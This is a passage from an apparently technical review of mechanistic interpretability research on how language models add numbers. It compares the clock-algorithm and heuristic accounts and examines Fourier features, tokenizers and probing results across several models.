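The method needed circle components at ten times their normal size, and its results varied from prompt to prompt. Steering succeeded for most targets with "seven months after January" but largely failed with "three months after January". Goodfire, where several of the researchers work, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" because of the enlarged circles, but concludes in the same article that "the proof is in the steering". The patching between tasks is better evidence because it inserts components that the model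 itself produced, at their normal size.

All these results come from Llama-3.1-8B. Feucht and colleagues caution that the mechanism may not exist in other models, and GPT-J seems to spread the combining step over several ungated MLPs.

A later study of the same model supports the distinction between representing values on a circle and calculating with that circle. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved Llama's vector for a weekday around the weekday circle in small, equal steps, starting in layer 2. The model's output hardly changed near each day but changed quickly between adjacent days. This suggests that the model represents the weekdays as seven separate states that happen to be arranged in a circle.

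Engels and colleagues had found signs that Mistral 7B represents weekdays continuously, with "very early on Monday" lying slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues found similar shifts in Llama, but these were at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the vector about as far. Moving a weekday's vector partway towards the next day's also had almost no effect on the hour that Llama predicted for a train's departure.

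Seven separate states would be consistent with a model that looks up a number for each day and adds the numbers elsewhere. But Gupta and colleagues mostly used sentences without arithmetic and didn't test the number circles in layer 18. Moving the sum in small steps from 14 to 15 on those circles would show whether Llama treats them as continuous or only responds to the positions of whole numbers.

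## Is it a clock algorithm or a collection of heuristics?

Each of the 28 addition neurons in Llama-3.1-8B responds to a fairly simple numerical pattern, such as an even sum or a starting hour that is a multiple of five. These neurons could be parts of one method that adds angles. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) interpret similar neurons differently in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They argue that language models have no general method for arithmetic and instead combine many simple rules, each covering only some problems. They call this a "bag of heuristics" and place it between memorizing answers and using an algorithm.

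### Sorting neurons into rules

Nikankin and colleagues studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J without training them further or including solved examples in the prompt. The problems covered addition, subtraction, multiplication and integer division, with operands from 0 to 300. Most of the detailed results come from Llama3-8B, a close relative of Llama-3.1-8B.

Activation patching showed that six attention heads, together with the MLPs, account for 97% of Llama3-8B's performance on addition. A linear probe could read the answer accurately at the last token only from layer 16 on, so the search for the arithmetic focused on the MLPs of the later layers. For each operation, about 200 neurons in each of these 16 layers were enough, or about 3,200 in total.

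They plotted each neuron's activation against the two operands, looked for recognizable patterns, and drew up five types of rule.

| Type of rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Range | the result lies between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | the first operand leaves 2 after division by 5 |
| Digit pattern | an operand has 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units place |
| Equal operands | a = b, which in subtraction calls for the answer 0 |
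| Several results (division only) | the result is 4, 5 or 7 |

For example, one neuron in layer 24 is highly active on subtraction problems whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of those numbers. On 226 − 68, it slightly raises the logit of 158, and so do other neurons whose rules fit the problem. In this account, the small increases add up until 158 has the highest logit. Neurons that respond to a single operand often seem to write information for later layers rather than raise the logits of likely answers.

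An automatic procedure then assigned the rules to neurons. If a rule covers k problems, the procedure takes the k problems on which a neuron is most active and counts how many fit the rule. For rules about the answer, it also uses how much the neuron raises the correct answer's logit. The neuron gets the rule as a label if more than 60% of the problems fit. The procedure gave at least one label to 91% of the important neurons.

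That threshold is stricter for some rules than for others. Only a fifth of sums leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, so 60% is far above chance for that rule. But half of all sums are even, so a neuron unrelated to parity would score about 50%, and one with only a modest preference for even sums would get the label.

### What happens without the rules

To test whether the labels matter, Nikankin and colleagues set all neurons labeled with a particular rule to zero. Accuracy on problems covered by that rule fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it generally fell less on other problems. They say accuracy didn't fall further because some neurons don't respond to every problem their rule covers, and because each problem also fits several other rules.

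A second experiment removed neurons chosen separately for each problem, using only those labeled with rules that the problem's operands and answer satisfy. This reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons with other labels. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training tested.

The rules developed gradually during Pythia's training, as neurons took on their final roles between step 23,000, the earliest checkpoint with good arithmetic, and step 143,000. At each checkpoint before the last, the neurons that already had their final labels made on average 79% of the total contribution from labeled neurons. On the project's web page, Nikankin and colleagues conclude that this makes "the existence of another algorithm-based mechanism unlikely".

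The experiments are good evidence that the labels identify neurons that matter for particular problems. They are much weaker evidence against the model using an algorithm, because the neurons that carry out an algorithm can also matter more for some problems than for others. If a neuron in a Clock circuit responds most strongly to sums ending in 5, removing it will reduce accuracy most on those sums.

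Nikankin and colleagues also cite the models' mistakes as evidence against a robust algorithm, but the Clock can make mistakes too because it computes with imprecise vectors. They tested whether wrong answers come from having too few relevant neurons. The problems Llama3-8B got wrong had more matching neurons on average than the problems it got right, but those neurons supported the correct answer's logit slightly less. This result fits a noisy algorithm as well as a collection of rules.

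The results for GPT-J and Pythia need particular care because the models solved 23% and 30% of the additions, respectively, under these conditions. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's study, which used smaller operands and an added instruction, GPT-J solved 80.5%. The two studies therefore describe GPT-J at rather different levels of competence, although both mainly analyzed problems it had solved.

The operations also share more neurons than Nikankin and colleagues suggest. They say that about 45% of each operation's important neurons are unique to it, but they also report that the neurons shared by two operations make up 54% of the two sets combined. If the sets are equal in size, two operations have about 70% of their important neurons in common. Many of the important neurons may therefore represent numbers in general.

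### When a wave counts as a heuristic

Suppose a neuron's activation is a pure wave of period 5 in the sum s = a + b:

cos(2π(s − 3)/5)

The neuron's activation is 1 when the sum s has remainder 3 after division by 5, 0.31 when the remainder is 2 or 4, and −0.81 when it is 0 or 1. The fifth of the problems that activate the neuron most are exactly those with remainder 3. The sorting procedure would therefore give this neuron a perfect score for the rule "the result has remainder 3 after division by 5", even though it is also a perfect example of a Fourier feature.

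The translation works in the other direction too. A neuron that outputs 1 for all such sums and 0 for all others follows

1/5 + 2/5 · cos(2π(s − 3)/5) + 2/5 · cos(4π(s − 3)/5)

which consists of a constant and waves with periods 5 and 2.5. Zhou and colleagues found peaks at both of these periods in GPT-2-XL.

A real neuron in layer 31 of Llama3-8B shows the same ambiguity. The ten numbers it raises most all end in 63 or 64, among them 164, 163, 464 and 363. Nikankin and colleagues give it two labels, "results with 6 in the tens place" and "results ending in 64". A wave of period 100 that peaks at 64 would also get both labels.

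Other neurons don't fit the four-period helix. One in the same layer raises the logits for 250 to 259 more than those for any other number. If its effect on the logits consisted of a straight line and waves with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, its effect on 254 would be exactly halfway between its effects on 154 and 354, because every wave has the same value at all three numbers. The neuron then couldn't raise 254 more than both of the others. Llama must use another component here, perhaps a longer wave or a separate representation of the hundreds digit. The ten numbers raised most by a subtraction neuron labeled for multiples of 8 are all multiples of 16, which doesn't look like a decimal pattern.

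Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that Llama3-8B uses a modified algorithm, partly because some of its neurons look different from those they found in GPT-J. Nikankin and colleagues regard Fourier features as only part of a more complex mechanism. The examples support this view, but they don't rule out a shared method behind the periodic part.

The two accounts differ over how a model obtains the sum. A neuron can respond to sums that leave 3 after division by 5 only if it, or something before it, has combined the operands. Labeling the neuron with a rule doesn't explain how they were combined. In the Clock algorithm, the model combines them by multiplying the waves of one operand by those of the other. A model could also use a stored table of digit pairs, in which the entry for 7 and 8 makes answers ending in 5 more likely.

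### A possible lookup table in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, seems to use something like this table. Researchers studied how it answers 36 + 59 using an attribution graph, a diagram of how internal features influence one another and the answer. One path carries the approximate size of the operands and makes answers in the right range more likely. Another path handles the units digits. It includes a feature that activates when one operand ends in 6 and the other in 9, and this feature makes answers ending in 5 more likely. Together the two paths lead to 95.

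The pattern extends to the other problems with operands below 100. Features for single operands feed into lookup features, which feed into features for the sum. Almost no feature represents the complete answer before the last layers.

These features belong to a replacement model, a more readable network that the researchers trained to imitate Haiku's MLPs with only a few features active at a time. It reproduces the MLP outputs with an error of about 22%, so a graph of the replacement model is a hypothesis about Haiku that researchers have to test by changing the same features in Haiku itself. Such interventions supported the two separate paths. But the replacement model imitates only the MLPs, so we can learn less from it about how attention contributes.

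It also can't settle whether Haiku stores a table or adds angles. A network that can use only a few features at a time will probably divide a continuous circle into separate pieces, perhaps one for each digit, even if the circle is continuous in Haiku itself. But Haiku also has features for numbers that begin with particular digits, such as 950 to 959, which are hard to describe with a few waves. The division into approximate size and last digit resembles what Zhou and colleagues found in GPT-2-XL and fits both accounts.

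### Tests that could separate the accounts

One could count the digit pairs each neuron responds to. A neuron that acts as a table entry for 6 and 9 should matter only for problems with those units digits. A neuron that multiplies two waves responds to many pairs, with a strength that changes smoothly from one digit to the next, so removing it should cause errors across many problems.

On this test, the period-5 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B suggest multiplication rather than a lookup table. A table for sums modulo 5 needs 25 entries, or 15 if the order of the operands doesn't matter. Feucht and colleagues found only six neurons for this period, and their combined output still pointed in roughly the right direction as the starting hour changed. Six neurons storing one entry each couldn't cover the table, so each neuron must contribute to several sums. The argument isn't conclusive,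 because neurons below the selection threshold or in other layers might store more entries.

Testing a model on problems it has never seen can rule out simple memorization. Llama3-8B solves 97% of the more than 90,000 additions with operands up to 300, and it is unlikely to have memorized them one by one. But a table of digit pairs or rules about ranges and remainders would also work for new problems. To tell a table from a Clock, one could train a model on sums in which the units digits 6 and 9 never occur together, though each occurs with other digits. A table would then have no entry for 26 + 49, while a Clock would need only the two angles.

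Researchers could also change the phases alone. On the period-10 circle, 27 sits at 252° and 48 at 288°. Moving the first forwards by 18° and the second backwards by 18° puts both at 270°, halfway between the digits 7 and 8. The sum of the angles is unchanged, so a Clock should still give a final digit of 5, while a table that responds only to whole digits should become unreliable. Feucht and colleagues' steering experiment doesn't test this, because they changed the phase of the finished sum and moved it only to whole-number positions.

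A model may also use both a clock algorithm and heuristics. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* argues that language models generally produce their outputs through combinations of parallel mechanisms, and that several combinations may be enough for the same task. If so, finding a lookup feature doesn't rule out a Clock in the same model. An ablation can also underestimate a mechanism's contribution when another mechanism compensates for its removal.

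Neither account necessarily extends to models that split numbers into single digits. Nikankin and colleagues warn that their analysis might give different results for such models. Kantamneni and Tegmark say that one such model, Gemma-2-9B, needs additional algorithms to put the digits together.

### How close are the small transformers?

The Clock algorithm comes from networks that differ from pretrained language models in several ways that matter here.

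| | Small transformers | Pretrained models |
|---|---|---|
| Task | only addition modulo p | ordinary addition, among countless other tasks |
| Wraparound | part of the task | absent from ordinary sums |
| Periods | p divided by a few whole numbers, such as 113/14 | mostly 2, 5, 10 and 100, plus 20 and 50 in Llama |
| Layers | usually one | 28 in GPT-J, 32 in Llama-3.1-8B |
| Linear component | unnecessary | some record of size, perhaps a line |
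| Product step | predicted waves found in the MLP, exact method partly explained | not isolated in GPT-J, partial signs in Llama |
| Clock and Pizza told apart | yes, though the labels are disputed | not in the studies of GPT-J and Llama |

Both kinds of model represent numbers as points on circles and can read an answer from the angle of the sum. Their tasks are less similar, because a pretrained model also has to keep track of the size of the numbers.

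Researchers first described the Clock for modular arithmetic, but Feucht and colleagues were surprised to find that Llama-3.1-8B can't do explicit modular arithmetic with the moduli 7, 12 and 24. This failure makes sense if Llama's circles serve decimal addition, because a sum's position on circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 doesn't determine its remainder after division by 7 or 12. It also shows that an angle-adding circuit, if Llama has one, doesn't give it a general ability to add on circles.

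The product step is the most important gap. Researchers have explained much of it in the small networks, but Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate it in GPT-J. Llama's split neurons come closer to a visible multiplication, but they appear in the calendar and clock questions, not in plain addition.

Telling the Clock algorithm from the Pizza algorithm will probably be harder in a language model than in a small network. A Pizza circuit should do poorly on numbers that lie opposite each other on a circle, unless circles with twice the frequency compensate. Pretrained models already have such circles, because they represent numbers with waves of periods 10, 5 and 2.5, each with twice the frequency of the one before. These could hide the Pizza algorithm's weakness, so a test would have to examine both the final logits and how the neurons combine the operands. The presence of these periods isn't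 evidence for the Pizza algorithm, since any representation of the last digit can contain them.

### Does attention or the MLP find the last digit?

Zhou and colleagues concluded from their filtering experiments that attention in GPT-2-XL mainly computes the remainders that determine the last digit, while the MLPs estimate the answer's size. The later studies attribute most of the modular computation to the MLPs. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute the sum's helix mainly to MLPs 14–18 in GPT-J, and Feucht and colleagues locate the addition in MLP 18 of Llama-3.1-8B.

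Llama3-8B fits the later view. Nikankin and colleagues found that patching its MLPs changed the output probabilities more than patching its attention heads. Three heads matter for all four operations, and each attends to one token: the first operand, the operator or the second operand. Blocking everything that earlier attention had brought to those tokens didn't affect performance, so these heads seem to deliver the operands without combining them. The head for the second operand is in layer 15, where Feucht and colleagues saw the offset arrive at the last token in Llama-3.1-8B.

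The two views may be compatible if the late heads in GPT-2-XL copy a sum that the MLPs have already computed. The five sum heads that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in GPT-J seem to do this, since they depend on earlier MLPs and write directly to the logits. Zhou and colleagues measured each module's direct contribution to the logits, so heads that copy a sum would appear to compute the last digit themselves.

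This explanation is inferred from GPT-J, and neither group tested it in GPT-2-XL. It also has to account for why removing the short waves from GPT-2-XL's MLP outputs lowered accuracy by less than two points. If the MLPs compute the last digit, that filter should have destroyed it. However, the MLPs could store the last digit in directions that the filter does not change, and the late heads could then move it into directions that affect the logits.

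Late copying can't be necessary in every model, because the six heads that Nikankin and colleagues found sufficient for addition in Llama3-8B are all in layer 16 or earlier. GPT-2-XL may divide the computation differently, especially since Zhou and colleagues had fine-tuned it on addition. Path patching could show whether its late heads get the last digit from earlier MLPs at the last token or directly from the operands.

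## Where do the periods 2, 5 and 10 come from?

The circuits in GPT-J and Llama start from number vectors that already contain waves. Zhou and colleagues traced these waves to pretraining by showing that GPT-2-XL trained from scratch on addition had no short-period peaks. Fu and colleagues trained small models, changing one thing at a time, to find what in pretraining produces the waves.

Their standard model, the transformer they compared with the LSTM, has about 300 million parameters and uses Llama 3's tokenizer. A linear probe decodes the last digit from the model's embeddings with a kappa (κ) of 85.4%.

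### Altering the text

Fu and colleagues trained the same model again with parts of the information in the text removed.

| Training condition | What the model can still learn from | κ at T = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | all of the text | 85.4% |
| At most 8 numbers visible together | surrounding text and a few other numbers | 77.2% |
| Text cut into windows of 64 tokens | nearby text and numbers | 72.0% |
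| One number visible at a time | surrounding text, but no other numbers | 45.0% |
| Text cut into windows of 2 tokens | one neighbouring token | 40.6% |
| Numbers swapped between texts | the order of numbers, but not how they fit the text | 28.8% |
| Numbers redrawn at random | how common each number is | chance |

Redrawing the numbers meant replacing every number in the text with a random one, picked in proportion to how often it occurs in the whole collection. A text about a 50-year-old with 2 children might then mention a 3-year-old with 120 children. This removes every connection between a number and its surroundings but keeps each number as common as before. The Fourier spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 remained almost unchanged in this and every other condition.

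Number frequencies alone can therefore produce the spikes, since their spectrum has the same peaks. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026), citing earlier work by Dehaene and Mehler, notes that round numbers are disproportionately common in language. To predict 50 more often than 47, a model has to give 50 an output vector that produces higher logits. The models use the same table for embeddings and output vectors, so the frequency pattern also appears in the embeddings.

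A probe can't recover the last digit from frequency alone; it also needs information from context. Fu and colleagues kept the text but replaced its numbers with numbers that appeared consecutively in other documents. The new numbers still followed one another in a realistic order but no longer matched the words around them, and κ fell to 28.8%.

For the condition with one visible number, they left the text unchanged but limited which earlier tokens attention could read. A barrier halfway between each number and the next kept the numbers from influencing one another. The surrounding words alone gave a κ of 45.0% for the last digit and 85.9% for parity, so these words evidently contain a good deal of information about what kind of number appears among them.

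The fall from 85.4% to 45.0% overstates how much the other numbers contribute, because the barriers also block the words on the far side. Where numbers are close together, this leaves the model very little text. The barriers also separate the parts of one long number, since Llama 3's tokenizer splits numbers above 999 into several tokens. Similarly, cutting the text into short windows removes distant numbers along with distant words. The experiments support the claim that text and other numbers both help, but they don't show precisely how much each contributes.

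Even with unchanged text, κ was only 63.5% for the remainder after division by 5, even though the last digit determines that remainder. A probe that gets about 87% of last digits right could give the right remainder at least as often, for a κ of at least 84% at T = 5. The model's representation therefore contains the information, but a linear probe with only five classes has to put numbers ending in 2 and 7 in the same class, and in this model it can't do this very well.

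Fu and colleagues also fine-tuned two of the pretrained models on adding numbers of up to six and nine digits. The model pretrained on unchanged text learned much faster than the one pretrained on text with redrawn numbers. The separable last digits may not be the reason, because the
second model's pretraining never included numbers in a meaningful context, and it presumably learned little about the sizes of numbers either.

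### Why co-occurrence can produce waves

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain how the contexts of words can give rise to waves. Their theory is about simple word embeddings such as word2vec, which depend only on how often pairs of words occur near each other. For words i and j, it uses the quantity

M(i, j) = (P(i, j) − P(i)·P(j)) / ½(P(i, j) + P(i)·P(j))

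where P(i, j) is the probability of finding the two words together and P(i) and P(j) are their individual frequencies. M is zero if the words occur together as often as chance would predict, and positive if they occur together more often. Earlier work had shown that the main directions of variation among the embeddings correspond to the leading eigenvectors of this table, the patterns that the table only rescales when it multiplies them.

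Suppose M depends only on the distance between two words. The pair January and February then has the same value as the pair November and December, and each row of the table for the months is the previous row shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of such a table are sines and cosines. The slowest sine and cosine, which complete one cycle a year, arrange the months in a circle. The Fourier transform of the curve that relates co-occurrence to distance gives the strength of each wave.

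Historical years don't wrap around, but the result is similar. If co-occurrence falls off exponentially with distance, the embeddings still consist of waves, with strengths

a = √(2σ / (1 + σ²k²))

where k is the wave's frequency and σ sets how slowly co-occurrence falls off. Fast waves are weaker than slow ones, so the years form a smooth curve with small ripples. Karkada and colleagues confirmed the predictions in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and found similar shapes in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google.

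They mention number lines as another sequence without wraparound, but tested the theory on months, years and US states. For numbers, the formula predicts a smooth encoding of their size, which language models do seem to have, but it doesn't predict spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10. Under the formula, waves get weaker as their period gets shorter, so a wave of period 10 is slightly weaker than one of period 11 and slightly stronger than one of period 9, and a wave of period 2 is the weakest of all.

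The spikes could come from a different co-occurrence curve, in which numbers appear together unusually often at distances of 10, 20, 30 and so on. The Fourier transform of that curve would have peaks at period 10 and at the shorter periods that fit into 10 a whole number of times, including 5 and 2. But the theory assumes that co-occurrence depends only on distance, so 43 and 53 would have to appear together as often as 40 and 50. That assumption fails if the pattern arises mainly because people mention round numbers together. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory to other kinds of symmetry, but tests it on months, musical chords and celestial objects, not numbers.

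Fu and colleagues built vectors directly from a co-occurrence table much like M. These vectors reached a κ of 27.1% at T = 10, close to word2vec's 29.3%. The group's transformer reached 45.0% even when it could see only one number at a time. Co-occurrence counts therefore carry some information about the last digit, but a language model extracts much more from the same text.

An experiment by Karkada and colleagues may help explain how a model could learn about numbers that never appear together. They set the co-occurrence of every pair of months to its chance level, and the months' embeddings still formed a circle. Words such as "ski" and "beach" are more common at certain times of year, so their co-occurrence with the months was enough to recover the months' order. Words that go with particular kinds of numbers could play the same role for last digits, though nobody has identified them.

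### Architecture and optimizer

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Fu and colleagues compared AdamW, long the usual choice for language models, with the newer Muon. They tried both on the transformer and on two recurrent designs, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2.

| κ at T = 10 | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4% | 72.1% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8% | 69.7% |
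| Mamba-2 | 76.7% | 80.1% |

All six models had nearly the same Fourier spectrum. The optimizer mattered about as much as the architecture, and neither optimizer was consistently better. The smaller differences may not be reliable, because the results seem to be averaged over repeated fits of the probe, not repeated pretraining runs.

The LSTM, trained only with AdamW, stayed at chance with both 4 and 12 layers, so depth wasn't the problem. Adding residual connections raised it above chance, but its κ at T = 10 was still only about half that of the other designs.

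In the transformer, the spikes and the probe's accuracy grew together smoothly from the start of training, without the delayed jump seen in the network trained on addition modulo 113. Fu and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, because a language model is continually trained on new text rather than on a small fixed set of examples that it could memorize.

### Training on addition alone

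The periods could also come from something other than text. Fu and colleagues also trained transformers from random weights on addition alone, using two random starts for each optimizer. In one version, the operands had up to nine digits and so could take several tokens. In the other, both operands and the sum were below 1,000 and took one token each.

With long numbers, every run produced sharp Fourier spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10, and probes for these periods were almost perfectly accurate. A stricter probe projected the embeddings onto a plane and predicted the last digit from the angle, assuming the ten digits sit in order around a circle. It was right 84% of the time, so the embeddings are arranged roughly in a circle by last digit, as well as being separable into ten groups.

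With short numbers, the outcome depended on the optimizer and the random start. Muon produced spikes at periods unrelated to 2, 5 or 10, and the probes stayed near chance. With AdamW, one run suddenly began to solve the test problems after 1.5 to 2 billion tokens, and the other never did. The angle probe was right only 11% of the time.

Fu and colleagues explain the difference by what the model has to predict. For 250617 + 130548 = 381165, the tokens are

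250 617 + 130 548 = 381 165

The last tokens of the operands add to 1,165, but the model has to write 165 and carry 1. It has to add modulo 1,000, even though the whole problem is ordinary addition. When every sum is below 1,000 and fits in one token, nothing wraps around, and a model could use a plain number line.

This explains why the model needs some form of modular addition, but not why the periods are 2, 5 and 10. Fu and colleagues argue that addition modulo 1,000 favours waves that repeat every 1,000 numbers, which leads to power at the divisors of 1,000. But in a list of 1,000 embeddings, every wave that the Fourier transform measures repeats after 1,000 numbers. A wave that completes seven cycles over those 1,000 numbers has a period of about 142.9 and works just as well for adding angles modulo 1,000. The network trained with modulus 113 used frequencies of this kind.

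The missing reason may be how the tokenizer groups digits. *IGC* (2025), which attaches a calculator to Llama 3.1, reports that the model's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left. In 1234567 + 89 = 1234656, the last tokens of the three numbers are therefore 7, 89 and 6. To write the final 6, the model has to extract the last digit of 89 and add it to 7 modulo 10. If Fu and colleagues' training problems were grouped this way, many of them would have required the last digit by itself.

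The way digits are grouped into tokens also affects how well trained models add. *Tokenization counts* (2024) tested this by using commas to split numbers into groups of three digits from the right, so that their tokens lined up by place value. With eight solved examples in the prompt, average accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8%.

To isolate the effect of the tokenizer, Fu and colleagues trained models on six-digit addition with two tokenizers. The one that split numbers into groups of three digits led to the usual spikes and good probes, while the one that turned most six-digit numbers into single tokens led to neither. This supports their explanation, but the second tokenizer needs close to a million number tokens instead of a thousand. Each token therefore appears far less often in training, which could also have kept the model from learning any structure.

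### Other numeral bases

If the periods come from decimal notation, another base should produce different periods. Fu and colleagues trained models on additions of up to six digits in bases 10, 15 and 16. The probes perfectly predicted remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 in base 10, and by 3, 5 and 15 in base 15. In base 16, the probes performed at chance and the spikes fell at arbitrary frequencies.

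Their explanation is the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which McCracken and colleagues had used to describe small networks. The theorem allows a model to replace addition modulo 10 with two smaller problems, because 10 is 2 × 5 and these factors have no common divisor. To find the last digit of 27 + 48, the model can add the remainders of 7 and 8 separately:

- modulo 2, 1 + 0 = 1
- modulo 5, 2 + 3 = 5, which leaves 0

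A decimal digit is determined by its remainders after division by 2 and 5. For example, 5 is the only digit that is odd and divisible by 5. In base 15, remainders after division by 3 and 5 work the same way. Base 16 has no such pair of factors, because its factors are all powers of 2. A hexadecimal digit that leaves 5 after division by 8 could be 5 or 13, and knowing that it is odd doesn't help, because both are odd.

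This explanation is incomplete for base 16. It explains why addition modulo 16 has no independent parts, but a model can use waves without them. For example, 113 is prime, yet networks learn addition modulo 113 using circles that give each number its own position. A circle of period 16 would work equally well for base 16 and would let a probe distinguish the digits. McCracken and colleagues also trained small networks on moduli such as 64 and 256, which are powers of 2, and found that the type of modulus made little difference to what the networks learned.

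The parity of a sum is also just as easy to compute in base 16 as in base 10. The sum of two odd digits is even in both, so the theorem doesn't explain why the base-16 model failed to separate odd numbers from even ones. Some models can learn powers of 2, since Fu and colleagues' probes on DeepSeek-V3 reached a κ of 98.4% for division by 4 and 95.4% for division by 8.

The base-16 model may have used its arbitrary frequencies to add angles, as the modulus-113 network did, which a probe for remainders would miss. Or the model may have failed to learn addition, since Fu and colleagues don't report how accurately it added. Training on bases such as 9, 11, 12 and 14 would test the explanation better, because 12 and 14, unlike 9 and 11, are products of smaller numbers with no common divisor.

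*Learning the greatest common divisor* (2023) suggests a simpler reason why the base matters. It trained transformers to find the largest number that divides two given integers, and the models were right only when the answer was a product of primes that divide the base. In base 10, the last digit shows whether a number is divisible by 2 or 5, but not whether it is divisible by 3. Final digits are also informative in a prime base, which the Chinese Remainder Theorem cannot split into smaller factors. In base 2, for example, final zeros show divisibility by 2, 4 and 8. On this account, a model learns the remainders it can read from the last few digits. That fits base 10 and base 15 well, but it makes the failure on parity in base 16 harder to explain.

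Neither account explains why DeepSeek-V3's embeddings also separate numbers by their remainders after division by 3, 7 and 9 (with a κ of 92.0% for 9).

### When the tokenizer splits numbers

Many models split numbers into digits, so they have no token for 27. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), PaLM, the early Llama models and the Qwen models give each digit its own token, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models have tokens for all numbers of up to three digits. Gemma 2 2B also splits numbers into digits. Its embedding table has only ten vectors for digits, so any wave of period 100 has to arise in the layers.

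A period of 10 takes almost no learning in a model that uses one token per digit. The numbers 1735 and 1835 both end in the token 5, so the residual stream at that position starts from the same vector. Karkada and colleagues found that years with the same last digit or last two digits have similar representations in Gemma 2 2B, and they attribute this to the tokenizer. A spike at period 10 in such a model's hidden vectors is therefore weak evidence that it has learned anything about numbers.

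The other digits are more informative, because attention has to bring them to the last token. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) trained a separate circular probe for each digit, using the hidden vector at the last token of numbers up to 2,000. They compared Mistral 7B, which has one token per digit, with Llama 3 8B. Averaged over all but the first few layers, the probes got every digit of a number right 92% of the time in Mistral and 91% in Llama. Accuracy was below 20% in most other bases. The two models therefore have much the same decimal representation despite their different tokenizers.

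These digit circles may be the same as the waves of the helix. A wave of period 100 turns by 36° every ten numbers, so a probe can read the tens digit by dividing the wave's circle into ten equal sectors.

Levy and Geva also tested whether Llama uses the circles. In prompts such as "375+0=", they reversed the components on one digit's circle, which should add 5 to that digit modulo 10. Changing the tens digit, for example, should turn 375 into 325. The model gave the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. A similar change along a linear direction worked less than 1% of the time. The circles affect the answer, but the low rate of exact success suggests that the model also gets the number from elsewhere.

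Fu and colleagues probed longer numbers, up to 999,999, in the middle layers of seven pretrained models. They again used the vector at the last token.

| κ for n mod T | T = 7 | T = 10 | T = 100 | T = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | −1.2% | 100.0% | 99.8% | 98.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | −0.5% | 99.1% | 98.5% | 92.1% |
| Mamba-2.8B | 2.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.7% |

Probing numbers that span several tokens is meant to be a harder test than probing single tokens, because the last token doesn't determine the whole number. But it often determines the remainder. Llama splits 123456 into 123 and 456, and 456 is already the remainder after division by 1,000. This fails only for some shorter numbers, such as 12345, which becomes 123 and 45. If the test numbers were spread evenly up to 999,999, nine in ten had six digits. A probe using only the last token could then reach a κ of about 91% at T =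 1000 and 99% at T = 100, almost exactly what Llama-3-8B scored.

Llama's results are therefore little evidence that it combines information from several tokens. GPT-2's results are harder to explain this way, because its tokenizer lacks tokens for nearly a fifth of the numbers below 1,000 and can't always form groups of three digits. For the Llama family, *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* provides better evidence, since its probes recovered the second-to-last token itself from the vector at the last token.
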